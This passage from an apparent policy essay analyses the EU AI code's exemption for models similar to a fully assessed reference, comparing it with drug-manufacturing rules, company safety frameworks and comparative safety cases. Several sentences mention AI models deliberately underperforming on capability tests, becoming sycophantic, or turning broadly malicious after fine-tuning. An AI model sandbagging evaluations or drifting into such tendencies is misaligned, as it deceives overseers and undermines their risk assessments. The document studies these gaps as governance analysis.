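| Kind of change | A change in how the manufacturer makes the product | Any, including an entirely new model |
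| What the comparison looks for | Any difference that could harm patients | Added capability, and known differences that raise the risk |
| If the provider cannot tell whether a difference matters | Further studies, possibly in people | A wider safety margin |
| What a pass allows | The old clinical data support the new product | The provider skips certain duties |
| Who decides | The manufacturer, with regulatory review that depends on the change | The provider, with a written justification to the AI Office |

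A lower score always passes the code's benchmark test, whereas under Q5E an unexpected fall in a drug's potency would need an explanation. A one-sided test makes sense for some risks. If a new model contains no more knowledge of how to make a pathogen than the reference model and refuses as reliably, it probably gives a would-be attacker no more help. A provider can make that argument even if the two models otherwise behave quite differently.

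The benchmark test works less well for loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers without making it more capable. A model changed in this way could easily pass the benchmark test, leaving the provider to rely on the test for known differences. That test covers a model's tendencies, and the provider's own evaluations might reveal the change. But a difference counts only if the provider knows about it, and OpenAI did not know how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was because no launch test measured sycophancy. A model that recognises a capability test and deliberately underperforms would also look safer than it is.

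The code gives no number for "negligible margin of error", which leaves the provider a lot of room. Some allowance is necessary, because if two equally capable models took ten independent benchmarks, chance alone would put the new one ahead on at least one about 999 times in 1,000. But suppose a provider ignored any rise that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On a 200-question benchmark where the reference scores 50%, a new model that was truly 5 points better would pass as no better than the reference about 83% of the time. With 5,000 questions, it would almost never pass.

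Under that reading, a provider would benefit from testing less, as in the earlier examples of significance tests. The required safety margin has to allow for measurement error, which supports a better reading, that a noisy benchmark should make the exemption harder to get. A provider could meet this requirement with a non-inferiority test on capability.

The code also does not require the two models to have anything in common beyond their results. The ladder of changes treats a new pretraining run as a new product, but Samwald and colleagues set no such limit. An earlier version of the idea may have been narrower, since the *Safety and Security Framework*, a template by the AI evaluation organisation METR, has a section on "safely derived models", which suggests one model made from another. In March, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) waived outside assessment for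 a model that could "be deemed sufficiently safe". By July, the exemption required a comparison with a specified kind of reference, whether or not the new model came from it.

### Can an exempt model become a reference?

Whether the code allows the gradual drift described in the previous section depends on whether model C can get the exemption by comparison with model B, when B got it by comparison with model A.

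A reference model released after July 2025 must have gone through the full risk assessment. One could argue that B meets this requirement even without an outside evaluation, because the code's instructions for that assessment don't require one for a similarly safe model.

B probably does not qualify. If A later loses its status as a reference, the provider may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of B's full assessment, which implies that B's assessment was incomplete until then. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and a chain of exempt models would work against that purpose. But they do not address the question directly, and the AI Office could settle it with a sentence of guidance.

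On this reading, the provider has to compare C with A or another fully assessed model, so the series has a fixed reference. Increases that were each too minor to count could add up under the permissive reading.

The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could still become a reference for some risks. If B had outside evaluation for cyberattacks but not for weapons, it could reasonably serve as the reference for cyberattacks only.

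### Models from before July 2025

A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can be a reference without having been through the full assessment. The code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time, and all three qualify on this point. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, complains that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. He says in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that it is unclear whether Google had run the tests by then. The lack of a full assessment would not disqualify the model as a reference.

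Some rule of this kind made practical sense because, on the first day, no model had completed the newly defined assessment. A period on the market without known disaster is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about systemic risks, which are rare and may take a determined attacker months to bring about. Claude Opus 4, for example, had been public for only seven weeks. Q5E has no equivalent rule, because a drug that never went through trials has no clinical evidence to pass on.

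The concession matters less each year because it applies only when the new model is not materially more capable than its reference, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of early 2025. It is now useful mainly for smaller, cheaper models that are about as capable as an old flagship. Some of these may have tendencies or safeguards quite unlike the old model's, so whether the concession should apply to them depends mainly on the test for known differences.

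### When a reference loses its status

If researchers find that a reference model gives serious help with building a chemical weapon, it can no longer be a safe reference for that risk. The provider then has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it, or to do the work the provider had skipped.

Six months is a generous allowance for completing the missing evaluation. In the code's examples, a public call for outside evaluators lasts 20 business days and the evaluators need at least another 20 to do their work, so a provider could probably finish in two or three months. Some AI models have a successor within six months.

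The six months do not let the provider ignore a known danger, though. Under other parts of the code, a serious incident involving a "similar model" is a reason to update the safety report, and the definition of a similar model includes the reference model. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. This link between the models' records is one of the code's best features, because a provider that relies on similarity to show that its new model is safe must also treat the old model's failures as a warning about the new one. Drug makers and developers that carry over a deployment record would benefit from the same practice.

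### What drafters and critics say

Campos describes the clause as "pretty broad ranging" and gives Claude models as an example. If Anthropic trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, showed that Opus, the largest, was safe, and gave the other two similar safeguards, it would have "very few specific things to do" for them. Anthropic would put its effort into the model most likely to be dangerous.

In this example the evidence passes between sibling models rather than from an old version to a new one. If all three came out on the same day, Opus would have no deployment record, so the other models would rely entirely on its pre-release assessment. That is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, because a smaller model in the same family usually has less of it. It is less reasonable for misbehaviour, because researchers have produced broad misalignment even in a model with half a billion parameters.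 Opus also could not be a reference until the AI Office had received the report on it, and the code sometimes lets providers deliver reports up to 15 business days late.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter do not mention the clause in their public statement on the chapter. They do call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which could affect whether anyone can check providers' justifications.

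Other critics object to how much the code leaves to providers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers make choices that shape a model's safety when they decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

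Both criticisms apply to the similarity clause, although neither is aimed at it. The provider chooses the reference, the benchmarks and how large an increase counts as negligible. It must justify the result to the AI Office, but the public may see none of this, because the provider doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

That may be why there appears to be no publicly known use of the clause. A company that used it would have little reason to say so, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody has. The AI Office is better placed to know, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It could publish how many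 models rely on the exemption, and for which risks, without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

### What prompts a new assessment

For a model already on the market, the code has broader triggers for reassessment than the benchmark test. A provider must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Possible triggers include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. A provider that changes the model deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for safety would no longer hold.

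METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn these duties into a policy. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and does not present it as an ideal. The developer would run quick tests after each stage of post-training, before giving the model new tools, and each time effective compute doubled. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with how efficiently the developer used it. The developer would run a full assessment after any material change.

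The template gives the deployment record a clearer role than the code does. It describes reference models as having "established safety records" and requires that the developer have no reason, from monitoring or incident reports, to think the reference poses an unacceptable risk. But it still makes weak use of the record, because a year of careful monitoring counts for no more than a month of little monitoring if neither produced alarming reports.

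Companies' own frameworks, in the 2025 versions listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, mostly used changes in capability as the trigger. Later versions may have replaced them.

| Company | What called for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment, meaning at least four times the effective compute on tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
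| OpenAI | A new frontier model, an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a change in deployment that makes the existing safety reports inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind | The first release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic's rule protected against one kind of drift, the accumulation of smaller updates, because it compared each model with the last fully assessed one. If each of four updates raised effective compute by half, the fourth model would have about five times the effective compute of the last assessed model and would trigger an assessment. None of the four would trigger one if Anthropic compared each update only with its predecessor.

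Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. In an addendum to the Claude Opus 4 system card, it argued that the new model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, which had undergone a comprehensive assessment less than three months earlier, so its policy did not require another. Anthropic still ran automated tests to check this assumption, and released the model under the same level of safeguards as Opus 4.

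This is a published argument from similarity. The evidence suits its purpose, because the question was whether the new model had crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and automated tests can detect a large jump in capability. The tests are much weaker evidence that the new model would behave like Opus 4 in long conversations or unfamiliar work. Anthropic was also extending an assessment, so it did not need to claim that Opus 4's record in use applied to its successor.

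OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That classification may have been correct, but it gives outsiders less to check than a comparison with a named earlier model would.

None of these triggers would reliably detect that a model's behavior had become worse. An update that made a model more sycophantic but no more capable would not meet Anthropic's numerical threshold, and probably would not meet the other companies' triggers either. The companies run other tests before release, but the decision to reassess catastrophic risk depended mainly on capability.

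Deployment data may come to play a larger part in risk assessments. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and the code's signatories met in July 2026 and discussed how information about real-world use could support these assessments. OpenAI already uses deployment data in this way when it replays old conversations with a new model. The replay generates new evidence about the new model, so it does not assume that the old model's safety record carries over.

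### Safety cases that compare two versions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates for AI safety cases. Each case has claims, evidence and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

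They include a comparative type of argument, in which a developer argues that its system is no worse than a baseline. They see this as a response to the lack of settled right answers for much of what AI systems do. They also list data from operation as evidence a case can use, and include a pattern for models that keep changing. A developer could combine these elements into a case based on parity between an old and a new version.

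For the health chatbot, such a case might claim that the new version misses acceptably few emergencies. This would need two supporting claims:

- The old version missed acceptably few emergencies in use. The evidence would be its deployment record, with an estimate of how many failures went unnoticed.
- The new version misses no more than the old one, within a margin that clinicians have accepted. The evidence would be a non-inferiority test on current cases.

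If the company were 95% sure of each claim, it could be as little as 90% sure of the conclusion. It would also have to defend the assumption that the test cases represent the emergencies patients will describe.

The claim that the old version was safe is easy to leave out. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Such a comparison can show that the new system adds no risk, but not that the risk is acceptable. The EU code has the same gap when a provider uses a reference model from before July 2025, since the provider may never have done a full assessment showing that the model was safe.

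A parity case would require more of the developer than the code's test for known differences. Under the code, not knowing about a difference can help a provider pass, subject to the safety margin. In a safety case, an untested attribute leaves a claim without evidence, and a reviewer can see that the evidence is missing.

Lee and colleagues want developers to revise the case with every test and update, have a government body or accredited third party check it, and store each approved version in a registry. This would suit a series of updates because a reviewer could trace each claim to the version its evidence came from.

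Lee and colleagues also warn that an outside company may update the underlying model without notice. A hospital that rents its chatbot's model could then have a strong safety case for a version its supplier has already replaced.
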